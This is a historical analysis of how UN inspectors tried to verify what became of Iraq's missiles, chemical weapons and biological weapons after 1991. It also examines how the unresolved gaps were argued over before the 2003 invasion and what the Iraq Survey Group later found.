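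UNSCOM could not establish what had happened to the parts, so it asked what Iraq could have built with them. International experts who met in Baghdad in July 1998 judged that by the end of 1990 Iraq could assemble a limited number of engines, despite continuing production problems, but could not make or assemble gyroscopes for missile guidance. The finding about gyroscopes made the missing pumps somewhat less alarming, but Iraq had kept some imported gyroscopes until late 1995. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) still could not rule out a small number of engines. It attributed the uncertainty to how thoroughly Iraq had destroyed the evidence of what it had achieved.

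### Liquids poured on the ground

Iraq said it had poured 1.5 tonnes of VX onto the ground. UNSCOM's samples from the dump sites contained traces of a breakdown product of VX and a stabiliser used in it. This supported Iraq's claim to have dumped VX there, but UNSCOM could not establish how much. The concentration in a soil sample depends on how far the liquid spread and how quickly it broke down, as well as how much was dumped. The same problem arose with 55 tonnes of choline, a VX precursor. Inspectors found its breakdown products at the dump site but could not calculate from them how much had been dumped.

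UNSCOM had much more success with a different VX precursor, phosphorus pentasulphide, accounting for 153 of the 157 tonnes that Iraq said it had destroyed on its own. It may have done this by counting barrels, as it did for an earlier loss of the same chemical. Iraq said that 85 tonnes had been lost in the 1991 war, and inspectors counted 168 empty barrels, enough for 34 tonnes. Inspectors can count barrels long after the contents have soaked away, but an empty barrel does not prove where the contents went.

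Iraq said that it had killed its surplus anthrax bacteria with a chemical treatment and then dumped them at al-Hakam, its main biological weapons plant. UNSCOM took samples at the disposal site and found live anthrax spores, although the treatment Iraq described should have killed them all.

Iraq first suggested that anthrax occurred naturally in the area, which UNSCOM did not believe, and then that the live spores came from waste discarded during production in earlier years. The second explanation contradicted Iraq's earlier statements. It would also have made the test useless, because inspectors would find anthrax in ground contaminated by production waste whether or not Iraq had dumped its remaining stock there in 1991. A fuller account of what happened to some of the anthrax emerged only after the 2003 invasion.

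UNSCOM had a similar difficulty with growth medium. Iraq said it had burnt and buried some near al-Hakam before the first biological inspection. Inspectors who visited in 1995 confirmed that medium had been burnt and buried there, but could not tell what types or how much. UNSCOM also found no evidence to support the quantities of any biological agent that Iraq said it had destroyed. Iraq admitted that it had calculated its production figures backwards or from memory, so inspectors would have had no reliable total to compare with the results of even a perfect soil test.

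### What the warheads had contained

UNSCOM got one of its best counts from the fragments of the special warheads, but chemical tests on the fragments cast doubt on what Iraq had said the warheads contained. Iraq said that 20 of the 45 warheads were chemical weapons and had held only alcohol, one of the two chemicals that combine to form the nerve agent in a binary weapon. It said that the other 25 were biological weapons and that no warhead had ever contained VX.

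Laboratories working for UNSCOM nevertheless found breakdown products of nerve agents, VX in particular, on a number of the fragments. On 22 and 23 October 1998, UNSCOM convened a meeting of international experts, attended by representatives of the three laboratories. The experts concluded that the VX products conflicted with Iraq's declarations. They also noted that all three laboratories had found chemicals left by decontamination compounds. These compounds are used to neutralise chemical agents, so a container that had held only alcohol would not have needed them.

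The evidence for decontamination products was stronger than the evidence for VX products. The experts concluded that all three laboratories had found decontamination products, but did not say that all three had found VX products. The decontamination finding cast doubt on Iraq's story about the alcohol but did not identify the agent. Iraq continued to deny that it had put VX into weapons and said its attempts to produce the agent had failed, although it admitted making 3.9 tonnes. In January 1999 UNSCOM was still asking Iraq to clarify the results.

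The dispute also affected the count. If Iraq had filled some warheads with VX, it had made a type of weapon it had never declared, and it might have had more warheads than the 75 it acknowledged. UNSCOM therefore would not decide whether the 43 to 45 warheads in the pits accounted for everything until Iraq had explained the chemical findings.

Iraq had declared five warheads filled with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. In 1998 UNSCOM sampled fragments at Nibai, the desert site where Iraq said it had destroyed the biological warheads, and found traces of anthrax spores on containers from at least seven warheads, more than the five declared. That July Iraq proposed reversing the figures, to 16 for anthrax and five for botulinum toxin. General Amer Rashid said the new figure for botulinum toxin was based on mathematical reasoning and the test results.

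The new version fit the laboratory finding of at least seven warheads only because Iraq had changed its account after learning of the finding, so the match confirmed very little. UNSCOM also pointed out that the new figures did not fit the other physical evidence and contradicted three years of statements by the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads. Iraq offered no supporting documents. It may have been honestly trying to reconstruct numbers that nobody had written down, but the revision was a poor way to persuade inspectors who already suspected it of fitting its story to the evidence.

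### Aerial photographs

A fragment in the ground is poor evidence of when someone put it there. Aerial photographs could help with dates, and the missile launchers are the clearest case. Before March 1992 Iraq claimed it had lost several imported launchers in its war with Iran in the 1980s. After that it gave a false date, July 1991, for their destruction.

Iraq took UNSCOM's experts to the site at Bismayah where it said the destruction had happened. The experts marked the spots with crosses large enough to see from the air. An aircraft photographed the crosses, and UNSCOM compared the new picture with older ones taken at the time of the supposed destruction. The comparison showed that nobody had destroyed anything at those spots at that time. UNSCOM put the finding to Iraq in July 1997, and a month later Iraq changed its date for the destruction to October 1991.

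The remains confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the launchers, but the photographs showed that it had lied about when. The army had kept working launchers for about three months longer than it admitted. The delay is important evidence about Iraq's intentions in 1991, but it does not suggest that any launchers remained in 1997.

The photographs of Nibai raised more serious doubts. UNSCOM's picture of 9 July 1991 had already contradicted Iraq's claim that it destroyed 15 special (biological) warheads there that day. After consulting international experts, UNSCOM concluded that the fragments on the ground also did not fit Iraq's claim to have destroyed all 15 at the same time. It inferred that Iraq had kept some of them past July, and perhaps missiles to carry them. The photograph and the fragments contradicted the same declaration, and Iraq would have found it hard to falsify both.

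UNSCOM also had photographs from October 1991 of biological R-400 bombs at a site that Iraq had not disclosed. Iraq said that by then it had "obliterated" the entire biological programme.

These pictures were more useful for disproving Iraq's account than for confirming it. A picture of empty desert on the stated day shows that the event Iraq described did not happen there. A crater on the right day would show that something had exploded, but not how many warheads were in it. UNSCOM also needed an aircraft to have photographed the right place at the right time, years before anyone knew the place would matter.

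### The R-400 bombs and the work of 2003

Iraq had developed the R-400 bomb in 1990 for chemical agents and later adapted it for biological ones. It said it had destroyed the 157 bombs filled with biological agents at al-Aziziyah in July 1991. The number came from a diary that recorded the destruction of 157 R-400s but not their contents. Iraq had previously declared 166. When the diary turned up, Iraq reduced the number of bombs it said it had filled with aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, from 16 to seven, which brought the total to 157.

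Inspectors could not tell from the markings which bombs were biological. Iraq said it had painted two black stripes on most of those meant for biological agents and coated the insides, but UNSCOM found partly coated bombs with and without stripes. In 1991 inspectors had seen the remains of 25 R-400s at al-Aziziyah, when Iraq was declaring 40 there, all as chemical bombs. In 1997 they found three more that had contained botulinum toxin, along with the remains of another 20. They found no trace of anthrax or aflatoxin on any of the pieces there, although Iraq said it had filled 50 bombs with anthrax.

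Since the explosions had made many of the R-400s impossible to count, UNSCOM tried to work out how many Iraq could have made. Each bomb had a tail section with a parachute, so the number of tail sections would set an upper limit. Iraq provided this information in 1998, but inspections ended before UNSCOM had finished checking it in the field.

In February 2003 Iraq returned to al-Aziziyah, a site inspectors had previously considered too dangerous to investigate fully, and began excavating. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), Iraq announced on 21 and 25 February that it had found two complete R-400 bombs, one of them with liquid inside, and the remains of what it counted as 118 more. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had unearthed eight complete bombs, two of them filled with liquid, and that samples were available for testing.

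If its count of 118 was right, Iraq had found 120 of the 157 bombs in February alone. UNSCOM had already accounted for as many as 60 by 1998, which would bring the total above 157, so UNMOVIC would have had to establish whether Iraq had counted some of those 60 again or had miscounted the fragments. UNMOVIC was still investigating when it reported at the end of February. Even so, this was the best new evidence on the biological bombs for years, and it came from a site where Iraq had used explosives. Blix warned that the excavation could at best establish how many bombs Iraq had destroyed there, not how many it had made.

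Iraq also hoped that technical methods might estimate the quantities of biological agents and chemical precursors that it said it had destroyed on its own by pouring them away. Its officials discussed this with Blix and ElBaradei in Baghdad on 8 and 9 February. Blix told the Council in March that Iraq had proposed such investigations for anthrax and a VX precursor. He thought that a result for anthrax would be open to interpretation, and that UNMOVIC would still have to establish how much Iraq had produced. His caution seems right, given what had happened with the earlier samples, but the tests might have shown whether Iraq's figures were at least plausible.

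UNMOVIC had meanwhile collected more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples at various sites. It had screened three quarters of them, and the results were consistent with Iraq's declarations. Such samples could have revealed undeclared work at a site, but they could not show how much material Iraq had put into the ground in 1991.

On 25 February Iraq also offered UNMOVIC metal fragments that it said came from its home-built missile engines. Iraq had found them in August 1997 but refused to give them to UNSCOM, because UNSCOM wanted to analyse them outside Iraq. On 3 March it suggested recounting the warheads and excavating the destruction sites jointly, and named eight people who had transported or destroyed them. UNMOVIC wrote three days later that it was not yet clear whether any of this would help. Inspections ended later that month.

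### How confident UNSCOM was

UNSCOM had graded its own confidence in January 1999. For chemical weapons it used three levels, according to what had happened to each item.

| What happened to the items | Confidence | Accepted | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq showed them to inspectors | "High" | 56,000 munitions, 411 tonnes of bulk agent, 2,810 tonnes of precursors | Small differences in the counts |
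| Lost in the 1991 war, according to Iraq | "A certain degree" | 34,000 munitions, 823 tonnes of precursors | 2,000 empty and 550 filled munitions |
| Destroyed by Iraq alone | "A lesser degree" | 13,660 munitions, about 200 tonnes of precursors | 15,900 empty and about 100 filled munitions, 1.5 tonnes of VX, some 50 tonnes of a VX precursor |

Even the highest grade did not mean inspectors had seen every item. The 56,000 munitions included 15,616 artillery shells that Iraq had converted to conventional use. Iraq presented documents on the conversion in 1998, but UNSCOM had itself accounted for only 1,779 of the shells.

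No inspector had watched the wartime destruction of Iraq's munitions either, but UNSCOM accepted about four fifths of the munitions that Iraq said it had lost in the war, compared with less than half of those that Iraq said it had destroyed by itself. For the largest group of war losses, 36,500 empty rockets, inspectors saw the wrecked storage buildings and evidence of many destroyed rockets, and Iraq produced surviving stock records showing that the rockets had been stored there. UNSCOM could not count the wreckage, but coalition aircraft had done the bombing, so Iraq could not have chosen a method that left little evidence.

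The exception was 550 artillery shells filled with mustard, a blister agent, which Iraq said it had lost shortly after the war. Iraq argued that the mustard would have long since decayed and that nobody needed to account for the shells. UNSCOM then recovered a dozen similar shells from a former storage site in 1997 and 1998, and tests showed that their mustard was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

UNSCOM was less confident about biological weapons. It had only "a degree of confidence" in the account of some items that Iraq had presented for destruction, and "far less" in the account of what Iraq had destroyed on its own. It had little or no confidence in Iraq's figures for the agent it had made, put into weapons or destroyed. It had no confidence that Iraq had destroyed all its bulk agent, or that no biological weapons remained in the country.

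## How "unaccounted for" was read before the 2003 war

When UNSCOM said it had no confidence in an Iraqi figure, it was judging Iraq's evidence, not claiming to have found a weapon. "Unaccounted for" likewise means only that nobody has established what happened to an item. Iraq might have melted it, miscounted it, never made it or hidden it. By March 2003, American and British ministers were citing a long list of such items in support of a war to disarm Iraq. The term's meaning had changed partly in the inspectors' own documents, after an argument in 1998 about who had to prove what.

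### The dispute of August 1998

Butler went to Baghdad at the beginning of August 1998 to review two months of work that he and Aziz had agreed on in June. He thought the missile and chemical files were nearly finished and proposed a further programme of four or five weeks. Aziz rejected it. According to Butler's *Letter dated 5 August 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) to the Security Council, Aziz said that only two questions mattered: whether Iraq still had forbidden weapons, and whether it could still make them. Aziz said the answer to both was no, and wanted Butler either to report this at once or to show Iraq any evidence to the contrary. Butler refused, and they cancelled the second day of talks.

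Aziz had a serious case, though he weakened it by adding that UNSCOM had "brainwashed" the outside experts. If inspectors accept only records, an owner who destroyed something without keeping any can never satisfy them, even by telling the truth. UNSCOM had searched for seven years with very broad powers and was monitoring the equipment that could have made new weapons. Aziz also argued that biological agents made more than eight years earlier would be useless by then. Delay also harmed Iraq. "Each day means suffering to the Iraqi people," he told Butler, according to the transcript of the *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*. Governments that wanted the sanctions to continue had little reason to stop asking questions, and Aziz complained that the United States and Britain had just used trivial points in an IAEA report to keep the nuclear file open.

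Butler first cited the text of resolution 687, which had no category for minor items. UNSCOM gave a better reason in the United Nations letter of January 1999. It wrote that if inspectors had to prove Iraq had kept something, the risk of serious error would be high, because Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. Under Aziz's rule, a government that hid its weapons well would be certified as having none, and it would also benefit from having destroyed the evidence.

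Butler could also point to a precedent. Before 1995, Iraqi officials had called UNSCOM's questions about the al-Hakam plant trivial and its experts incompetent. UNSCOM kept investigating, partly by calculating how much growth medium Iraq could not explain, and was right about the biological programme. If it had accepted Aziz's rule in 1994, it would probably have had to stop investigating.

The precedent was weaker than it looked, however. In early 1995 Iraq denied ever having had an offensive programme, and a large quantity of missing growth medium was good evidence against that denial. By 1998 Iraq had admitted to the programme and said it had destroyed the products without keeping records. Inspectors would then expect gaps in the accounts whether or not Iraq was lying, so the gaps were much weaker evidence of a lie.

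Butler also argued that telling the Council Iraq had no weapons would not get the sanctions lifted, because its members would ask for his evidence and reject the claim when he had none. He believed that documents could solve most of the problem. Iraq had recently handed over 11 pages from an engineer's notebook that it had withheld since 1997, and he said in the *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks* that they had been very helpful to the missile team. The notebook showed that Iraq still had some useful papers, but not that it had records of the destruction.

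UNSCOM had the better legal argument, and Aziz conceded this when he agreed that Iraq had no legal right to decide which issues were major. But a burden of proof only determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A taxpayer who cannot produce his receipts loses the deduction, but that does not show he never spent the money. Iraq's failure to prove its case could justify more inspections and continued sanctions under the rules it had accepted, but could not establish that it still had weapons.

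After the talks collapsed, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, called for "a comprehensive reassessment", The Independent reported. This had not taken place when UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their inspectors on 16 December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes.

### UNSCOM's last report and the Amorim panel

UNSCOM's main finding in January 1999 was that Iraq's claims to have no forbidden weapons, and no ability to make them, were "not able to be verified", which carefully left open whether they were true. UNSCOM was less careful about its priority issues, the short list of gaps it most wanted Iraq to close. It wrote that Iraq's failure to resolve these would point to "more ominous explanations" for the other things it had been unable to verify. This treats a failure to produce evidence as evidence of something worse, which is reasonable if Iraq was withholding the evidence,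 as UNSCOM firmly believed, but not if the evidence had never existed.

The missile propellant shows how such inferences could build on one another. Only the forbidden missiles used this fuel, so UNSCOM argued that if Iraq had kept any, it had probably kept missiles too. That argument was sound, but UNSCOM had shown only that Iraq had not supplied an inventory of what it had destroyed, not that Iraq had kept any propellant. A reader who overlooked the "if" could infer from the missing inventory that Iraq still had propellant, and from the propellant that it still had missiles.

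The document that Iraqi officials had taken back from a chief inspector in July 1998 created a much larger gap. According to its figures, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, and UNSCOM concluded that this invalidated the starting point of its chemical accounting. Iraq might have kept the bombs or overstated how many it had dropped on Iran, or the document might have been incomplete, as Iraq later claimed. Because the gap came from comparing two sets of wartime figures, inspectors could not resolve it by excavation.

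On 30 January 1999 the Security Council set up a panel, chaired by Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to review the state of Iraq's disarmament. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel's conclusions, which Amorim (1999) sent to the Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, were more favourable to Iraq than UNSCOM's had been. The panel found that inspectors had eliminated "the bulk" of the forbidden programmes, although important questions remained. Some participants thought the investigation might have reached an impasse, with inspectors learning less each year.

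The panel accepted that inspectors might never achieve complete verification. Some uncertainty was inevitable in any attempt to prove that easily hidden items were absent. Inspectors could describe the uncertainty that remained, but how much to tolerate was "a policy judgement" for governments.

The panel also recommended merging UNSCOM's two separate operations, one investigating the old weapons and the other monitoring factories to ensure that Iraq made no new ones. UNSCOM had designed the monitoring on the assumption that Iraq would disclose everything first. Under the panel's proposal, inspectors would assume that Iraq knew how to rebuild its programmes, look for the critical stages at which they could detect an attempt, and continue to investigate the old questions. Tighter monitoring would compensate for what they could not establish about the past, and it could become less intrusive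 as Iraq resolved more of those questions.

The report did not clear Iraq, since the proposed system would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. The Acronym Institute noted that the US State Department welcomed the report for recognising that disarmament issues remained. Someone arguing Iraq's side could just as accurately have quoted the sentence about the bulk of the programmes.

The Council adopted much of the plan in resolution 1284 of 17 December 1999, which created UNMOVIC. The Council told UNMOVIC to identify the "key remaining disarmament tasks" and to define precisely what Iraq had to do about each. UNMOVIC read the second requirement as protecting Iraq from requests for more evidence once it had supplied what inspectors first asked for. Iraq still refused to admit the inspectors for almost three years, which prevented the monitoring on the ground that the plan relied on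 to offset the old uncertainty. Governments now also had to ask what Iraq might have made since 1998.

### Resolution 1441 and the December declaration

On 8 November 2002, with the United States threatening war, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441. In it, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and demanded that it cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively". The Council also warned that false statements or omissions in a new declaration, together with a failure to cooperate fully, would be a further breach.

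Under resolution 1284 Iraq could make progress by completing a list of defined tasks, but under resolution 1441 governments could also judge that it had failed to comply because of its attitude or because it acted too late. In March 2003, Blix described some of Iraq's efforts as active, "or even 'proactive'", but said that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could not count as immediate.

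Iraq submitted its declaration on 7 December 2002. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, said it ran to 13,000 pages, many of them irrelevant. Blix was disappointed that it contained no new documentary evidence. One would expect a declaration like this if Iraq was hiding weapons, but also if it had neither weapons nor records, because it would then have had little to add to what it had said in 1997. The declaration could have settled the matter only if Iraq had possessed good evidence and chosen to include it.

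Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden since 1998. UNMOVIC replied that such a declaration "needs to be supported by evidence". The demand was reasonable but hard to meet, because a programme that does not exist produces no documents. The best Iraq could offer was access to its factories and an explanation of what they had been doing. In October it had given UNMOVIC four years of overdue site declarations, and UNMOVIC had relatively little trouble getting into the sites.

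### UNMOVIC's list

UNMOVIC drew up its list of open questions from UNSCOM's last report and the Amorim panel's, which it checked against a database of about a million entries. It first identified about 100 unresolved issues, then grouped them into 29 "clusters" in the working document of 6 March 2003. For each cluster, it gave the background and its assessment, and suggested what Iraq could do. An issue counted as unresolved if convincing evidence was lacking or, "in a few cases", if the evidence conflicted with Iraq's account. UNMOVIC admitted that it was often hard to list every way Iraq might resolve an issue, even when the issue was easy to describe.

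UNMOVIC then reduced the clusters to a dozen main issues for the work programme that resolution 1284 required. It submitted the programme on 19 March, the day after the inspectors left Iraq and the day the invasion began. The Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business in Iraq* summarises the programme, and the passages it quotes show how much UNMOVIC's judgements varied.

| Item | The gap | UNMOVIC's judgement |
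|---|---|---|
| Imported Scud missiles | Two of 819 | "It cannot be excluded" that Iraq kept some |
| R-400 bombs | At least 300 to 350 | It could not "discount the possibility" that filled bombs remained |
| Mustard munitions | 550 shells and 450 bombs | It was "possible" that usable ones remained |
| Sarin-type munitions | Nearly 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 bombs | Old ones were "unlikely" to be usable |
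| Botulinum toxin | Iraq could have made twice the 19,000 litres it declared | Any left was unlikely to be very potent |
| Anthrax | Iraq could have made well over twice the 8,445 litres it declared | A "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres escaped destruction |

In most of these judgements, UNMOVIC said only that it could not rule something out, and the two about sarin and botulinum toxin are mildly reassuring. On anthrax, however, the inspectors said that Iraq had probably failed to destroy a large stock, which "may still exist". Governments did misread the inspectors, but a minister who warned of 10,000 litres of anthrax was only slightly exaggerating what UNMOVIC had written.

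UNMOVIC relied on several estimates to reach that figure. UNSCOM had calculated that Iraq's equipment could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres of anthrax, and that the missing growth medium would have been enough for 15,000 to 25,000 litres. UNMOVIC did not believe Iraq's claim to have stopped production in 1990. It estimated that in early 1991 Iraq had at least 7,000 litres more biological agent than it admitted, most of it probably anthrax. These estimates are fairly good evidence that Iraq had made more than it declared, but much weaker evidence that it had not destroyed the extra amount. A crew that poured away 8,000 litres without measuring it could have poured away 18,000 the same way. Iraq's false production figures did suggest that it was concealing something, but it might have been concealing how much it had once made.

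In May 2003 Blix reported that neither the inspections nor Iraq's declarations had shortened the list of unresolved issues. According to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited before. It found illegal missile engines, a few empty chemical rocket warheads and a small quantity of a mustard gas precursor, but no stockpile.

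Most of the unaccounted-for list concerned what Iraq had made and destroyed by 1991, and finding a warehouse empty in 2003 could not settle that. Inspectors could therefore keep finding nothing without removing any item from the list, even though those results should have made large stockpiles seem less likely. The excavation at al-Aziziyah did make progress. Together with UNSCOM's earlier finds, it accounted for 128 of the 157 biological R-400s. A government that judged the danger by the length of the list would have missed most of what the inspectors learned that winter.

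### What ministers said on 7 March 2003

Blix briefed the Security Council on 7 March 2003, and foreign ministers responded at the same meeting. Straw and Colin Powell had both read a 167-page draft of the clusters document. Their comments can be compared with what Blix had just said about the same subjects.

Blix reported that UNMOVIC had examined buildings and used ground-penetrating radar at several locations, and that "no underground facilities for chemical or biological production or storage were found so far". Powell referred to "underground facilities that we know exist". He argued that if Iraq really wanted to disarm, it would show them to the inspectors and nobody would need to search. The argument assumed that the facilities existed. If they did not, Iraq had nothing to show, and Powell would have counted its failure to show them as further non-cooperation.

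They also disagreed about the Al Samoud 2, a new missile that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq had destroyed 34 of these under supervision by that morning. Blix said "Lethal weapons are being destroyed," and that this was not "the breaking of toothpicks". Powell replied that "we don't know how many missiles there are". He had a point, because inspectors again lacked a reliable baseline, and Iraq had recently added to the doubt by declaring far fewer imported engines for these missiles than it had bought.

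The third comparison concerns the unaccounted-for munitions. Blix called for "credible accounts", or the items themselves, "if they exist". Powell read out UNMOVIC's finding on the R-400 bombs, including that it could not rule out that some filled ones remained. He then said, without explaining the figure, that Iraq "had and still has literally tens of thousands of delivery systems". The largest such gap on UNMOVIC's list was about 15,000 empty rocket warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed. Powell may have been including ordinary shells and rockets that Iraq could have converted, but in that case the claim had little to do with hidden weapons.

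Straw drew a similar conclusion from the interviews, which Blix had called useful "despite remaining shortcomings". Straw described the restrictions on them as "the most incriminating evidence that Saddam has something to hide". Iraq's government routinely intimidated people, so a frightened witness was weaker evidence of hidden weapons than Straw suggested.

Powell said that the Council "must not allow Iraq to shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors", which had been UNSCOM's position in August 1998. Straw said that the Iraqis did not need the inspectors' 167 pages of questions, because "they have the answer book already". This is a good argument against a government that knows what it did, but Iraq had told the Council in 1997 that it had no records of the destruction. If that was even mostly true, there was no answer book for much of what UNMOVIC wanted to know. Straw also said that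 the truth "takes only seconds to tell". Iraq had been telling the Council for years that it had no weapons, but it could not prove this.

The opponents of war read the same findings and thought they called for more inspections, but did not claim that Iraq had complied fully. Germany's foreign minister said that Iraq's cooperation did not yet meet the UN's demands, and France wanted the inspectors to set priorities and report every three weeks.

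### Disarmed in substance

Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, argued in Arms Control Today in 2000 that Iraq should be judged by whether it still had a meaningful weapons capability rather than by whether every item was accounted for. By that standard, he said, Iraq had already disarmed, because inspectors had destroyed its main weapons plants or put them under monitoring, and whatever it might have kept was too little to matter militarily.

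Ritter was an unexpected person to say so. He had resigned in August 1998 because the Security Council would not enforce Iraq's obligations. In a statement that the Acronym Institute reproduced, he said this made "a mockery of the mission". Critics could fairly ask what had changed, when no inspector had been in Iraq since that December. But the two positions are compatible, because a state can defy its inspectors and still have very little left to hide.

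His standard suits missiles best. Two missing missiles out of 819 would not have given Iraq a useful force, and building more requires factories and test flights, which inspectors and satellites can detect. Large chemical arsenals also require plants and many tonnes of material. For these weapons it is reasonable to ask whether Iraq could still fight with what it might have kept, and in 1998 it almost certainly could not.

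It suits biological weapons much less well. A few hundred litres of anthrax would fit in a small building and could kill many people if spread effectively. The Amorim panel pointed out that Iraq could make such agents quickly and in volume with simple equipment that also had civilian uses. Someone worried about an attack on a city, rather than a battle, would not be much reassured that Iraq had lost most of its arsenal.

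But this objection also weakens the case for insisting on a full account of 1991. If Iraq could make new anthrax quickly, even perfect proof that it had destroyed the old stock would not have provided security for long. UNMOVIC believed Iraq still had the fermenters, growth medium and seed cultures it needed. Inspectors watching those fermenters would have reduced the danger more than a reliable count of what Iraq had poured into the ground. The Amorim panel recommended something close to this kind of monitoring.

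### The intelligence reviews of 2004 and 2005

Three official reviews later examined how the intelligence agencies had reached their conclusions. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the main judgements in the American estimate of October 2002 were overstated or lacked support in the intelligence. It blamed the analysts' shared presumption that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes, which led them to treat ambiguous evidence as conclusive and give too little weight to evidence against it.

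In the same month, Britain published a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service and no relation of UNSCOM's chairman. It found that analysts had underestimated Iraq's programmes before the 1991 war and then overcorrected by leaning towards the worst case. Their estimates tended to lose their caveats as they circulated, and the worst case became the accepted view.

The American presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb came closest to addressing the 1998 dispute. In March 2005 it concluded that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by looking for proof that Iraq had no active programmes, when they should have required positive evidence that it did. The Security Council had good reason to put the burden on Iraq, because the Council was deciding whether Iraq had met its obligations. But intelligence analysts have to judge what is probably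 true, and a rule about who must supply the evidence doesn't help them do that.

The agencies also had what they took to be direct evidence of new programmes, including reports from defectors and intercepted purchases. Much of it was wrong, but agencies that already believed the missing stockpiles still existed had less reason to question a source who claimed to have seen part of them.

### How far the gap contributed to the war

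Historians disagree about why the United States invaded, and the importance of the missing evidence depends partly on who is right. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. One, which includes Melvyn Leffler and Robert Jervis, holds that the Bush administration sincerely feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and that the attacks of September 2001 made it unwilling to tolerate risks it had previously accepted. The other, which includes Ahsan Butt and Stephen Wertheim, holds that the main aim was to preserve American dominance and that the weapons served largely as a pretext. (Some of its members put more weight on spreading democracy.)

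If the first school is right, Iraq's failure to account for its weapons helped to cause the fear. Leffler and Jervis point out that Saddam had obstructed inspectors for years, which made it reasonable to suspect that he meant to resume production. If the second school is right, that failure mostly made the war easier to justify. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later doubted that weapons were the principal cause and called them the "public face" of the decision. Both schools have limited evidence because most of the American documents remain closed. As Stieb notes, the first school relies heavily on the accounts of officials who have an interest in saying that they acted out of fear.

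The gap alone did not lead to the invasion. It was at least as wide in December 1998, when the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain responded then with a few days of bombing. Stieb finds few analysts who think the invasion would have happened without the attacks of September 2001. The attacks changed how much uncertainty the American government would accept, but not the facts about Iraq's rockets or anthrax. The Amorim panel had identified how much uncertainty to accept as a political decision.

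Closing the gap in 2002 might not have stopped the war either, since a much better account of Iraq's nuclear programme had not ended suspicion about it. The IAEA had a coherent picture of the programme and had found no sign that Iraq had kept weapons or the means to make them. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei reported no plausible evidence of a revival and said that documents about a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Yet the nuclear threat had been central to the American case since the previous September, when Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned that the "smoking gun" might be a mushroom cloud. Powell replied to ElBaradei that the IAEA had come close to wrongly clearing Iraq in 1991. He also told the Council that the issue was Iraq's intent, not how many clusters of questions remained unanswered.

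The gap probably mattered more in the Security Council and in Britain than in the White House. Because of it, Straw could correctly say that none of the ministers who spoke before him had claimed Iraq was in full compliance. Governments that opposed the war could not say that the inspectors had cleared Iraq, so they had to argue for more time.

The unrecorded destruction may have had its largest effect earlier. If Iraq had destroyed its weapons under supervision in 1991, UNSCOM would have had far less to reconstruct, and the Council might have faced a decision on sanctions well before 1998. Aziz and Butler might never have quarrelled, and inspectors might have been monitoring Iraq's factories in September 2001. This is speculative, since Iraq would still have had to admit its biological programme, and some governments may have wanted to keep the sanctions while Saddam ruled.

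Historians also disagree about whether the diplomacy of late 2002 was a genuine attempt to avoid war or a way of legitimising a decision that Bush had already made. If it was genuine, convincing records of the 1991 destruction might have prevented the war, even in the last months before the invasion. If Bush had already decided, such records would have made the war harder to defend but probably would not have prevented it.

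## What was learned in Iraq after the invasion

After Saddam Hussein's government fell, the search for its weapons no longer depended on its cooperation. The Iraq Survey Group's American, British and Australian experts could go where they liked, question captured officials who had run the programmes, and read papers Iraq had never meant to hand over. The group's first head, David Kay, had led the June 1991 inspection that prompted Iraq to destroy its hidden weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, Kay reported in October 2003 that he had found a secret network of laboratories but no weapons. He resigned in January 2004 and was replaced by Duelfer, another former UN inspector.

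The Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* followed in September 2004. (The DCI was the director of central intelligence, whom Duelfer advised.) The group judged that Iraq had destroyed almost all its hidden weapons in 1991, and it found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions afterwards. The evidence on particular weapons was much more uneven. Some of the old gaps closed and others stayed open, and UN inspectors turned out to have accepted at least one false Iraqi account.

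### Interviews, searches and captured papers

The Iraq Survey Group relied heavily on interviews. Iraq had employed about 200 chemical weapons scientists, including about 60 key experts. The group tried to contact nearly 150 of the 200 and spoke to almost 30 of the key experts. None said they had worked on chemical weapons after 1991 or knew of anyone who had. The group acknowledged that many of the officials it interviewed had lied to UNSCOM, but it thought most were now being truthful. In a note he added to the group's report in March 2005, Duelfer warned that witnesses facing trial might later change their stories.

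These witnesses had reasons to deny their own part in anything illegal. But Saddam could no longer punish them for talking, and a prisoner who could lead the Americans to a hidden stockpile would have had something very valuable to offer. Duelfer thought that if a capability had survived, someone among so many available participants would probably have given a concrete indication of it. This argument is stronger for an arsenal that hundreds of people would have known about than for a few vials in one scientist's refrigerator. Duelfer expected that any future surprise would most likely involve biological weapons.

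Although the group had free access, its technical experts fully evaluated only about two dozen of Iraq's more than 10,000 weapons caches, less than a quarter of one per cent. Looters, wartime bombing and coalition demolition crews had already disturbed or destroyed many munitions. An explosion during a mission in April 2004 and a later suicide car bombing killed four soldiers working with the group. Because of the danger, it ended its site visits in November 2004. It had concentrated on the places that pre-war intelligence analysts considered most suspicious. At the Musayyib depot, which analysts had linked most strongly to chemical weapons, it found that there had been no chemical activity. The search was therefore good evidence against particular pre-war claims, but poor evidence that no old shells lay forgotten elsewhere.

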